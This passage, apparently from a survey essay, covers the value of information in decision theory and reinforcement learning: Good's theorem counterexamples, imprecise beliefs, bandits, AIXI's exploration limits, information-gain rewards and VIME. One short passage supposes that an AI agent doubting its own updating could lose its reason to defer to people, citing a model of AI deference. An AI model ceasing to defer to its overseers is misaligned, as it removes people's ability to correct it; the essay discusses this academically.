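Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* retells a harsher case from Ahmed and Salow. A clock face has four unmarked positions, and a glance from a distance shows the hand's position only to within one step either way. The agent may bet that the position is odd, bet that it is even, or not bet. A bet wins $0.40 or loses $0.60. If the hand is at 2, the agent learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3, becomes two-thirds confident of "odd", bets on it and loses. The evidence misleads in the same way at every position,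 so an agent that looks is certain to lose $0.60. The agent could avoid this loss by noticing that it gets the evidence "1, 2 or 3" only when the hand is at 2, but the example assumes that it cannot do so because it cannot tell exactly what its evidence is.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst rejects cases like the sandalwood wall because he holds that when two possible bodies of evidence overlap, one must contain the other. Das finds no reason to believe this, since sight and smell can fail independently. One could instead limit evidence to appearances, which a person supposedly can't mistake. Das doubts this too, because someone who expects scalding water may briefly mistake an icy sensation for a hot one. The remaining option is to give up conditionalization, which in the first wall case would mean leaving one's confidence at 0.99 despite having evidence that settles the question.

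If Das is right about evidence, it is rational for an agent in these situations to refuse free information. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject either externalism or conditionalization, but the examples alone don't show which one to reject.

### Beliefs without exact probabilities

A person may not be able to give a single probability that Germany will win the next World Cup. Wheeler, for example, would pay at most €10 for a ticket worth €100 if Germany wins, and would sell such a ticket for no less than €90. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities and represent them with a set of probability functions.

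Bradley and Steele show how free information can hurt an agent whose beliefs can be ranges of probabilities. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and a marble is drawn from it at random. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the agent learns which urn was selected, it gives black a probability of exactly 0.5, because each of the twenty marbles is equally likely to be drawn, and the bet has an expected value of 1. Once it knows the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. This widening is called dilation, and it happens whichever urn was selected.

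The effect on behaviour depends on the decision rule. An agent that follows gamma-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. It takes the bet when it doesn't know the urn, with an expected gain of 1 unit, but declines once it knows the urn and gets 0. It would therefore give up anything less than 1 unit to avoid being told.

Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that excludes an option only if some other option beats it under every probability function in the set. To explain it, they picture the agent as a committee. One member, Mrs. Black, thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn. If she alone controlled the later choice, learning the urn would be worth 1.5 to her. But the committee may bet or decline whichever urn it is, so learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth a little under 1, so neither option clearly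 beats the other and the rule permits both.

They prove that this holds generally. For each member, the range of possible values for learning includes the value of learning and then choosing the option that is best according to that member. By Good's theorem, this is at least the value of choosing now, so learning cannot be worse across any member's whole range. Learning is therefore always permitted, and the rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid it. They also argue that any plausible rule for imprecise beliefs, including this one, sometimes permits such a payment.

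On their view, agents may sometimes avoid free evidence, but a rule that requires them to avoid it, as gamma-maximin does, is defective. Ye notes that Das has since proposed another rule for agents with imprecise beliefs, and that Das's claim that free evidence has value covers only agents who follow that rule.

### Preferences that weight risk

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) argues that looking for more evidence is sometimes irrational because the gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Her theory lets an agent give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The agent values a gamble by taking the utility of its worst outcome and adding the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well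 as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which Ye uses in a worked example.

| State | Probability | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious agent values A at (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 0.278 and B at −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.139, so it chooses A. Suppose it can first find out whether state 3 holds. If it does, both gambles pay 0. If not, the probabilities of the other two states rise to 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent values A at 1.111 and B at 1.222, so it switches to B. Finding out therefore gives it B's payoffs in every state. Before the test, it values those payoffs at 0.139, less than the 0.278 it assigns to A, so it prefers not to find out. An agent that maximizes expected utility would take B with or without the test and be indifferent to it.

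The switch violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which an outcome shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them. Some decision theorists regard the resulting aversion to information as a serious objection to theories like Buchak's. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue instead that, if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares about having accurate beliefs. Neth weakens the objection, because under expected utility theory an agent that doubts its own updating should also refuse information. Refusing information is therefore rational for the cautious agent if its caution is rational, and the theorem cannot be used to settle whether that caution is rational without assuming expected utility theory.

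### Keeping to a plan

Ye's repair is to require certainty that the agent will follow the plan that looked best beforehand, out of all the plans the evidence makes possible. Certainty that the agent will respond rationally at each step isn't enough, because the agent at the clock does that and still loses $0.60. For an agent that meets Ye's condition, more evidence is always at least as good as less. At the clock, it can keep to "don't bet, whatever I see" and lose nothing. The cautious agent can keep to gamble A, and the agent at the urns can bet on black whichever urn it hears named.

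This is because evidence gives an agent new plans without removing any. With the 80% test of the two boxes, an agent can open the correct box 80% of the time wherever the prize is, which no plan based on the 60% test achieves. The agent can also do anything with the 80% test that it could do with the 60% test. Ye shows that having more available plans in every decision problem is equivalent to having a more informative experiment, a result close to Blackwell's.

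The repair requires the cautious agent to take gamble A when it values B more highly. An expected-utility maximizer that can identify its evidence never faces this conflict, because the act that will look best later is already part of the best plan. Ye also excludes agents that doubt their own updating and cases where the state depends on the act. The repair does not help Ann or the players in Osborne's game.

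### Which failures matter for artificial agents

A bargaining program whose opponents know what data it receives is in Column's position, and it may do better by visibly giving up a data source. If its opponents can't tell what it has read, it doesn't have this reason to refuse data.

Neth points out in a note that doubts about updating also apply to machines, since any physical system can malfunction. The problem is combining evidence wrongly, rather than uncertainty in the evidence itself. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to an agent that receives only likelihood ratios, numbers for how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and combines them correctly. But if a program reads the 80% test backwards with probability q, the test is worth 2 − 6q units, and the program should refuse it when q is above 1/3. Neth also mentions a 2017 model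 by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for making AI agents defer to people in every case, which assumes that information never has negative value. A machine that doubted its own updating might lose that reason to defer.

Limited memory can also make free information harmful. Suppose an agent can store only one test result and already has the result of the 80% test, which makes its choice of box worth 8 units. Seeing the 60% test's result would overwrite the stored one and reduce the value of the choice to 6 units, so the agent should decline the free look. If it could store both results, seeing the second would neither help nor hurt, because the agent should follow the 80% test whatever the 60% test shows.

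## Exploration that comes from planning for task reward alone

Good's theorem concerns information that an agent can get before it acts. An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to act to learn, and the most informative action may yield less reward than the best action it already knows. Researchers call it exploration when an agent acts to learn and exploitation when it acts on what it already knows. An agent with no reward for information can still balance the two correctly if its plans account for what it will learn as it acts.

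### Beliefs as part of the state

A Markov decision process describes a task by listing the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability of each reward and next situation given the current situation and action. An agent that knows these probabilities can ignore the past, but one that doesn't needs the past as evidence about which process it is in.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, set out the standard treatment, the Bayes-adaptive problem, which dates from work by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. A state of this problem is a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's situation and h is the history of everything it has observed, done and received. The history determines the agent's beliefs P(M | h) about which process M it faces. Rewards and transitions are averages over those beliefs:

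R(s, h, a) = Σ_M P(M | h) R_M(s, a)

P(s′, r | s, h, a) = Σ_M P(M | h) P_M(s′, r | s, a)

After action a, reward r and new situation s′, the history grows to h′. The value of a state under the best policy then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of the states that may follow:

V(s, h) = maxₐ [ R(s, h, a) + γ Σ P(s′, r | s, h, a) V(s′, h′) ]

The sum is over the possible rewards and next situations. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

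This equation already includes the value of information (VOI). V(s′, h′) is the value of choosing well with the beliefs the agent will hold after the observation, so the later maximum is inside the average, as in Good's proof. If h replaced h′ on the right-hand side, the agent would plan as though it would never learn anything. The difference between the two versions is what the observation is worth for later choices.

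*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives three conditions for such an equation. First, the agent needs a summary of the past that it can update step by step and that determines the probabilities of what comes next. Its beliefs provide this summary. Second, its total reward must split into an immediate reward and a remainder. Third, evaluating a gamble in two stages must give the same result as evaluating it all at once. Expected utility meets the third condition, but the cautious agent with r(p) = p² does not. It values gamble B at 0.139 in one stage and at 0.306 in two, so the equation does not describe its preferences.

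### A known arm and an unknown one

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull. Suppose the agent knows that one arm gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. Another arm either gives a reward of 1 on every pull, with probability q, or always gives 0. The agent has N pulls.

If it tries the unknown arm first, it either keeps pulling it and collects N, or wastes one pull and collects 0.6 on each of the others. The plan is worth qN + (1 − q) × 0.6(N − 1), which exceeds the 0.6N from the known arm by

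0.4qN − 0.6(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 and N = 10, trying the unknown arm is worth 7.7 units and ignoring it is worth 6. The first pull has an expected reward of 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the known arm's. After that pull, the other nine are worth either 9 or 5.4, which averages 7.2. Without the information they would be worth 5.4, so the VOI is 1.8 and the net gain is 1.7. An agent that planned only one pull ahead would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and never try the unknown arm.

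| q | Information from the first pull (bits) | Fewest pulls that make trying the arm worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.811 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 149 |

The first pull yields the same number of bits however many pulls remain, but it is worth more to the agent when the agent can use the result in more later pulls. An agent that is going to try the arm should therefore do so at once.

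At q = 0.05 and N = 28, the expected gain from finding a better arm is 0.56 units and the expected loss from a wasted pull is 0.57, so the agent doesn't try the arm. It never tries it later either, because the expected gain shrinks as fewer pulls remain. There is a 5% chance that the agent is forgoing 0.4 units on every pull, or 11.2 in all. A free answer would still be worth 0.56 units to the agent, but the expected loss from pulling the arm to find out is slightly larger.

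### One number for each arm

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that an agent with several unknown arms can calculate one number for each arm separately and always pull the arm with the highest, instead of planning for every combination of beliefs about all the arms. This number, called the arm's Gittins index, is the fixed payment per pull that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the arm while free to switch to the payment at any time.

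For the arm that always or never pays, the index λ solves

λ/(1 − γ) = q/(1 − γ) + (1 − q)γλ/(1 − γ)

which gives λ = q/(1 − γ(1 − q)). With q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 the index is 0.909, so the agent tries this arm before one that pays 0.6. The arm's expected payment is 0.5, and the remaining 0.409 comes from being able to keep the arm if it pays and drop it if it doesn't. At q = 0.05 the index is 0.345 when γ is 0.9 but 0.840 when γ is 0.99, so only the more patient agent tries the arm.

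Richard Weber later gave a proof that shows why the rule works. In it, the agent pays a fee for each pull of an arm. An arm's fee starts equal to its index and drops to match whenever the index falls below it, so the agent never has a reason to quit. No policy can make a profit on average at these fees, so no policy's expected reward exceeds its expected fees. An agent that always pulls the arm with the highest index breaks even on average. It also pays the highest fees first, which, with discounting, makes its total fees as large as possible. No other policy can therefore have a higher expected reward.

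The argument holds only if the arms are independent and change only when the agent pulls them, the discount factor is constant, and there is no final pull. If one arm's results are evidence about another, or if switching arms reduces the reward, the arm with the highest index may not be the best choice.

### Information and opportunity

Outside bandits, an action can also move the agent somewhere better or worse. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating brings a reward of 21 per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush brings a reward of −5. With probability 0.1 the bush yields 150 per step, and otherwise it yields nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

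Staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar goes to the bush and finds food, it stays and collects 150/0.05 = 3,000. If it finds none, it returns to the weed, and the value counted from its first bite at the bush is about 374. Arriving at the bush is therefore worth 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374, or about 637, and setting out from the weed is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600. Since this is more than 420, the caterpillar should check the bush. If it discounted the future more heavily, with γ below about 0.815, it should stay on the weed.

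Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state into two parts, where h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

They call the bracketed part the value of information and the rest the value of opportunity. Under its initial beliefs, the caterpillar expects 600 on the weed and 637 at the bush, so moving to the bush raises the value of opportunity by 37. If it then finds food, it expects 3,000, and the value of information is 2,363. If it finds none, it expects 394, and the value of information is −243.

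This quantity is calculated for one actual history, so bad news can make it negative, whereas VOI in decision theory is an average taken before the agent looks. The quantity's average over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is about +18.

They use the split to classify the extra rewards that designers add. A reward for prediction error or information gain substitutes for the value of information, while a reward for being near a goal substitutes for the value of opportunity. Either kind can mislead an agent when it poorly reflects the real value, as a reward for prediction error does when there is noise. They also use the split to derive a form of bonus that, under stated conditions, leaves the best policy unchanged.

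It also explains why a bonus might be needed. Lidayan and colleagues model many common learning algorithms as choosing the fixed policy that looks best on average under current beliefs, without allowing for later changes of policy. Such an algorithm assigns a value of 280 to going to the bush and staying there, and 420 to remaining on the weed, so the caterpillar never checks the bush. The plan worth 600 is not among the algorithm's options because what the caterpillar does at the bush depends on what it finds. A bonus for learning can lead the algorithm to choose the bush, but the designer then has to decide how large the bonus should be.

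### Why optimal agents stop exploring

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild modeled a shop that doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. A shop that follows the optimal policy eventually settles on one price for good, and with positive probability that price is the less profitable one.

The same thing happens with a known arm that gives a reward of 0.6 and an arm that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability, if the agent initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. With γ = 0.9, the unknown arm's Gittins index is about 0.70, so the agent tries it. After one failure, the index drops to about 0.50, and the agent returns to the known arm. It then gets no more evidence about the other arm, so its low estimate never changes. If the true probability is 0.8, the first pull fails one time in five, and the agent then stays with the worse arm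 permanently.

AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more prior probability, and maximizes expected reward over all of them. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) writes AIXI's choice as alternating maxima over actions and averages over observations, which is the Bayes-adaptive equation written out step by step. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts AIXI with agents that receive novelty bonuses, because AIXI explores only where it expects the result to be useful and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

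Hutter conjectured that AIXI would, on average over time, come to act optimally in every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof that uses an environment where staying gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and exploring requires a walk with no reward. The walk grows longer over time, until it takes up nearly all of the future that counts in the agent's planning.

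A Bayesian agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate with experience. If it kept taking the walk forever, it would eventually forecast almost no reward each time it set out. But the agent gave the true environment some prior probability w, and since that environment is deterministic, no observation reduces this probability. Staying is therefore always worth at least w/2 to the agent, so at some point it stops taking the walk. It then can't distinguish its environment from one where the walk has begun to lead to a reward of 1 forever, and there it would receive 1/2 per step when it could have 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

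Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 the change never comes. The agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to the change having already happened at step 0. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the change will never come is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying, although the change might come at step 101.

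### Beliefs that block exploration

A prior can prevent exploration from the first step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy. This prior gives a high probability to environments in which the first departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, these environments and the harmless ones produce the same observations, so nothing it observes can change their relative probability. The agent departs from the policy only if the future reward it expects from continuing to follow it falls below a small threshold that the designer of the prior can choose.

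In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep an agent pulling any given arm whose expected reward is nonzero. When the agent has to predict a sequence of bits, the prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not the results of actions it never takes.

In the earlier example, trying the unknown arm wasted at most one pull, so a large enough N always justified it. This is no longer true if the arm might be a trap. Suppose the unknown arm permanently breaks both arms with probability p, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 on every pull. Trying it is worth (1 − p)N and the known arm is worth 0.6N, so the agent refuses to try it whenever p is above 0.4, however large N is.

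The Bayes-optimal agent does converge to optimal behaviour if there are finitely many situations, every situation can be reached from every other, and the agent looks further ahead as time passes. Leike points out that the last condition matters, because an agent with a constant discount factor may fail to converge even where no mistake is permanent, as in the bandit examples.

### Whether stopping is a defect

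An agent that maximizes expected reward must stop exploring once it expects further exploration to reduce its total reward. At q = 0.05 and N = 28, an agent that tried the unknown arm anyway would earn more in 5% of cases, less in the other 95%, and slightly less on average. Orseau's result shows that a reward-maximizing agent can miss something better, but it doesn't show that the agent could have expected to earn more by exploring further.

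Critics of this behaviour apply another standard, asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment the agent considers possible, its performance approach the best still achievable from its current situation. Some agents meet this standard by exploring more. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding Thompson sampling to AIXI as a remedy for bad priors.

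Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality can lead to an agent's destruction or incapacitation. If an agent tries some course of action only finitely many times, there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent can't ignore that environment, so it has to try every computable course of action again and again, at least if its real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. If one of those actions has a fixed chance of destroying the agent, and the agent keeps getting opportunities to take it, then the agent will be destroyed with probability 1. It can avoid this only by losing the ability to reach its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. They conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable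 behavior".

Leike and Hutter also doubt that the standard measures the right thing. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap meets the standard, because every policy does equally badly from there.

If an agent stops exploring too early in an observer's judgment, the thing to correct is therefore its overly pessimistic prior or its heavy discounting of the future, not its planning. But an agent that never tests a pessimistic belief can't discover that the belief is wrong. In a simulator that the designer can reset, forcing extra exploration guards against this and does little harm. Where mistakes are permanent, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

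### Approximating the optimal plan

Exact planning is impractical for most tasks because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, each pull has four possible outcomes, so there are over a million possible histories of ten pulls. If each arm's success rate is fixed, the agent only needs to count the successes and failures on each arm, which leaves 286 possibilities after ten pulls. In a task with 10 situations and 4 actions, it would have to track 400 counts, one for each possible transition. Gittins's shortcut also no longer applies, because each action changes which choices come next.

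Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, replace planning over future beliefs with a bonus. Their agent averages the possible processes into one, plans as if that average were the truth, and adds to the reward for each action

β/(1 + n)

where n counts how often the agent has taken that action in that situation, including any imaginary observations built into its prior, and β is a weight. They prove that, with high probability, this agent performs almost as well as the exact Bayesian plan on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

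Many earlier methods aimed for near-optimal behaviour in the true process rather than the best average under a prior, so they used bonuses that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Kolter and Ng show that a bonus that shrinks as fast as theirs fails to meet this stricter aim in some tasks. This is expected because their method imitates an agent that sometimes stops exploring before it finds the best option.

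A count is a crude measure of what remains to be learned. One pull settles everything about the arm that always or never pays, but the bonus β/(1 + n) doesn't reflect this. If n starts at 0 and β = 2, an agent that compares each pull's expected reward plus bonus with 0.6 will pull a worthless arm three times before giving up. (The example lies outside Kolter and Ng's theorem, which assumes a prior that the agent updates by counting.)

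Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), instead base the bonus on the variance of the agent's beliefs about rewards and transitions. For the same arm, the variance falls to zero after one pull, so the bonus disappears. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the variance bonus comes with a bound relative to the best policy for the true process, while Kolter and Ng's bound is relative to the best Bayesian policy and allows faster learning.

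Sorg and colleagues tested their variance bonus in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which an agent searches a cave for a monster and can use prior knowledge of how the cave works. The bonus performed well with many different weights. When the agent instead received a heavily weighted bonus proportional to 1/√n, it spent most of its time on safe actions that gave it no information, such as turning in circles.

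## How information gain is turned into a reward

A bonus based on visit counts or on the variance of beliefs is a stand-in for how much an agent still has to learn. Information gain measures the learning itself. If θ is the unknown quantity and y is the result of an experiment, Lindley's expected information gain is

I = H(θ) − average of H(θ | y)

which is the expected fall in entropy. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists equivalent forms, one of which exchanges the two quantities:

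I = H(y) − average of H(y | θ)

Here H(y) is the surprise the agent expects from the result. H(y | θ) is the surprise it would still expect if it already knew θ, so this part is due to chance. Expected information gain is the difference between the two, which is the part of the expected surprise that learning about θ could remove.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose θ is the probability that a coin lands heads, and the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Heads and tails are then equally likely on the first flip, so the expected surprise is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An agent that knew θ would expect 0.5 nats of surprise, averaged over the possible values of θ. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the flip's expected information gain.

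The change in beliefs gives the same number. The agent's prior density for θ is 1 everywhere. After heads it becomes 2θ, and the KL divergence of the new density from the old is

∫ 2θ ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 − ½ = 0.193

Tails gives the same result by symmetry.

| Flips so far | Expected surprise of the next flip (nats) | Part due to chance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
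| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.110 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.022 |
| 100 heads, 100 tails | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.0025 |

The agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 in every row, so its expected surprise stays the same, and a reward for surprise would be as large for the 201st flip as for the first. Expected information gain falls roughly as 1/(2n) after n evenly split flips. A thousand flips should yield about 3 nats of information in total, but 696 nats of surprise if half of them land heads.

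An improbable result can carry a lot of information or none. If the first ten flips all land heads, an eleventh head brings 0.087 nats of surprise and an information gain of 0.004, while a tail brings 2.48 nats of surprise and a gain of 0.382. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi describe an improbable result from which an observer learns almost nothing. If two rival hypotheses each give an observation a probability of one in a thousand, the observation has 6.9 nats of surprise, but its information gain, or Bayesian surprise, is zero because it doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.

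Itti and Baldi also tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts where people look. They recorded 10,192 eye movements from eight people watching video clips, and a computer model calculated how surprising each part of the picture was in features such as colour and motion. About 72% of the movements went to places with above-average surprise, and this rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at together. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the best of the five other measures they tried. This doesn't establish that people value information for its own sake, because looking at whatever has just changed is also useful.

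A designer turns information gain into a reward by rewarding the agent after each observation by the amount of information it gained. The average reward equals the expected gain only if results occur as often as the agent's beliefs predict. After ten heads in a row, the agent expects to gain 0.035 nats from the next flip. If the coin is fair, the average reward for that flip is about 0.19 nats. An agent that plans from its beliefs uses the expected gain, while one that learns by trial and error responds to the rewards it receives.

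### Information gain as a forecaster's value of information

Lindley's measure began as a criterion for judging experiments and was not part of a formal decision problem, as *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) recounts. Bernardo (1979) supplied one in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. A scientist must report a probability density q for θ and receives utility ln q(θ), the logarithm of the reported density at the true value.

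If the scientist's actual belief is p, the expected utility of reporting q is

∫ p(θ) ln q(θ) dθ = −H(p) − KL(p from q)

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the scientist does best by honestly reporting p, which has an expected reward of −H(p). On average, the experiment raises this reward by the expected reduction in entropy, which is Lindley's measure. Lindley's measure is therefore a value of information for the scientist, as it was for the forecaster whose loss is surprise.

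In the coin example, a forecaster who has seen no flips reports a density of 1 everywhere and earns ln 1 = 0. After one flip, the forecaster reports 2θ or 2(1 − θ) and expects to earn 0.193 units, so the first flip is worth that much to the forecaster. The flip after ten heads and ten tails is worth 0.022 units.

Other decisions give other measures. *Changes in Utility as Information* points out that any convex function of beliefs defines a measure of information. If the agent has to guess the value of θ from a list and earns 1 unit for being right, for example, the function is the probability of the likeliest value. Bernardo's argument for the logarithm starts from two requirements. The score must be proper, so that honesty is the only best policy, and it must be local, so that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the value that turned out to be true. The blog post *Expected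 Information as Expected Utility* works through the result that any sufficiently smooth score meeting both requirements has the form

A ln q(θ) + B(θ)

The term B doesn't affect comparisons between experiments, because the agent's possible new beliefs average to its old ones. A only sets the scale. McCutcheon's *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (2019) proves a version of the result for forecasts of a finite set of possibilities, without the smoothness assumption.

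Locality is the harder requirement to defend. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees and two forecasters each gave 20 degrees a probability of 0.1. One put the rest on 19 degrees and the other on −40. A local score depends only on the probability given to the true value, so it gives both forecasts the same score, although most people who use forecasts would much prefer the first. Bernardo defends maximizing information by arguing that scientists usually can't say in advance what their results will be worth. The logarithmic score is then a reasonable substitute for an unknown utility, but that justification doesn't apply when the agent already has a task with its own losses.

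An information reward with weight η therefore also rewards the agent for forecasting whatever its model describes, and η sets the reward per unit of information. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* makes the same point about forecasters in general, that the scale of a logarithmic score is the price of information. The designer decides what the agent is rewarded for forecasting by choosing what θ covers, and some rewards for language-model agents limit it to the answer to the user's question.

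An observation can lower the forecast's actual score, but the information reward is never negative. If the coin's true bias is 0.25 and the first flip lands heads, the density the agent gives to 0.25 drops from 1 to 0.5. Its forecast's score falls by 0.693 nats, but the information reward is 0.193 nats. The KL divergence measures how much the agent expects its new forecast to outscore its old one, judging by its new beliefs. Designers use it because they usually never learn the true θ and so can't calculate the actual change in score.

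When the truth is available during training, a designer can reward the actual improvement in an agent's forecast. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, built agents that see an image only a small patch at a time and choose which patch to look at next. In one task, the agent has to judge whether the person in a photograph is wearing a hat. The agent also forecasts the whole image. After each look, it receives the resulting improvement in the forecast's logarithmic score as a reward, in addition to the reward for the task. Bachman and colleagues found that this extra reward improved performance on the tasks. The reward suited these tasks because most of the difficulty lay in finding the informative part of an image within a limited number of looks.

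### VIME

Exact updating is easy for a coin but impractical for a neural network, where the unknown θ is the whole set of weights. *VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration; Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses an approximation called variational inference, which replaces the exact new beliefs with the closest distribution of some simple form.

VIME's dynamics model is a Bayesian neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, rather than the single number it would have in an ordinary network. VIME treats the weights as independent.

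1. The agent acts and observes the next state.
2. The algorithm makes a trial update of the weight distributions. It looks for new distributions that give the observed state a high probability while staying close to the old ones, and to save time it takes only a single step towards the best compromise.
3. It calculates the KL divergence of the new weight distributions from the old.
4. It divides this by the typical KL divergence in recent experience, using medians from earlier trajectories.
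5. It multiplies the result by η and adds it to the task reward. Any standard reinforcement-learning method can then train the policy on the total.

For independent normal distributions, the KL divergence is a sum over the weights. If the old distribution of a weight has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the new one has μ′ and σ′, that weight contributes

ln(σ/σ′) + (σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²)/(2σ²) − ½

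Suppose a weight's mean moves by 0.1 while its standard deviation stays the same. The move contributes 0.02 nats if the standard deviation is 0.5, but 2 nats if it is 0.05, because there was much less uncertainty about the weight's old value.

The trial update is used only to calculate the bonus. The network learns once per round of training, which was 5,000 steps in most of the tasks, from random samples of stored transitions. An agent that repeats the same transition within a round therefore collects the same gain each time, although an exact Bayesian learner would gain less with each repeat.

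The scaling also changes the reward per nat. If the typical gain falls from 0.193 to 0.022 nats, as with the coin, the typical transition still receives a bonus of η, so the reward per nat rises almost ninefold. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the bonus still loses its influence, because the differences between transitions disappear once the network has learned everything. But dividing by a small median magnifies those differences too, so they have to shrink faster than the median for the bonus to lose its influence. The scaling makes η easier to set, but the typical bonus no longer shrinks as information gain falls.

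Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks in which the agent gets no reward until it has already done something difficult:

- In MountainCar, it earns 1 unit when an underpowered car escapes a valley.
- In CartPoleSwingup, it earns 1 when it has swung a pole upright.
- In HalfCheetah, it earns 1 when a two-legged runner has moved more than five units forward.

The experiments compared VIME with adding random noise to the agent's actions and with a bonus for the network's prediction error. All three used the same learning algorithm, TRPO, and ten random seeds. Agents with random noise almost never reached the goal, and those with the prediction-error bonus also did poorly. Agents with VIME reached it in most cases.

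In SwimmerGather, a harder task, a two-link swimming robot has to collect apples and avoid bombs. VIME learned coordinated movement there before receiving any task reward, which earlier methods with random exploration had failed to do. On tasks with frequent rewards, VIME helped in most cases but was redundant in the simple CartPole task, where following the reward already leads to the best policy. On MountainCar, a wide range of η values worked. When η was too high, the agent kept exploring instead of pursuing task reward, and when it was too low, the results were the same as without the bonus.

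These experiments compare VIME mainly with undirected exploration, so they don't show that the improvement came from measuring information. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports a more demanding comparison with SimHash, which groups similar states and gives larger rewards for reaching groups the agent has seldom visited. SimHash doesn't use a model of the dynamics. VIME did better on HalfCheetah, SimHash did better on SwimmerGather, and they did about equally well on MountainCar. TRPO without either bonus failed on all three tasks. In these tasks, having a systematic reason to visit new states mattered more than the choice of measure.

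### Disagreement among several models

A simpler way to detect model uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they agree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to predict the next observation, or rather a set of features extracted from it. Each network started from different random weights and learned from its own random resample of the agent's experience. The reward for taking action a in state s is the variance of their predictions:

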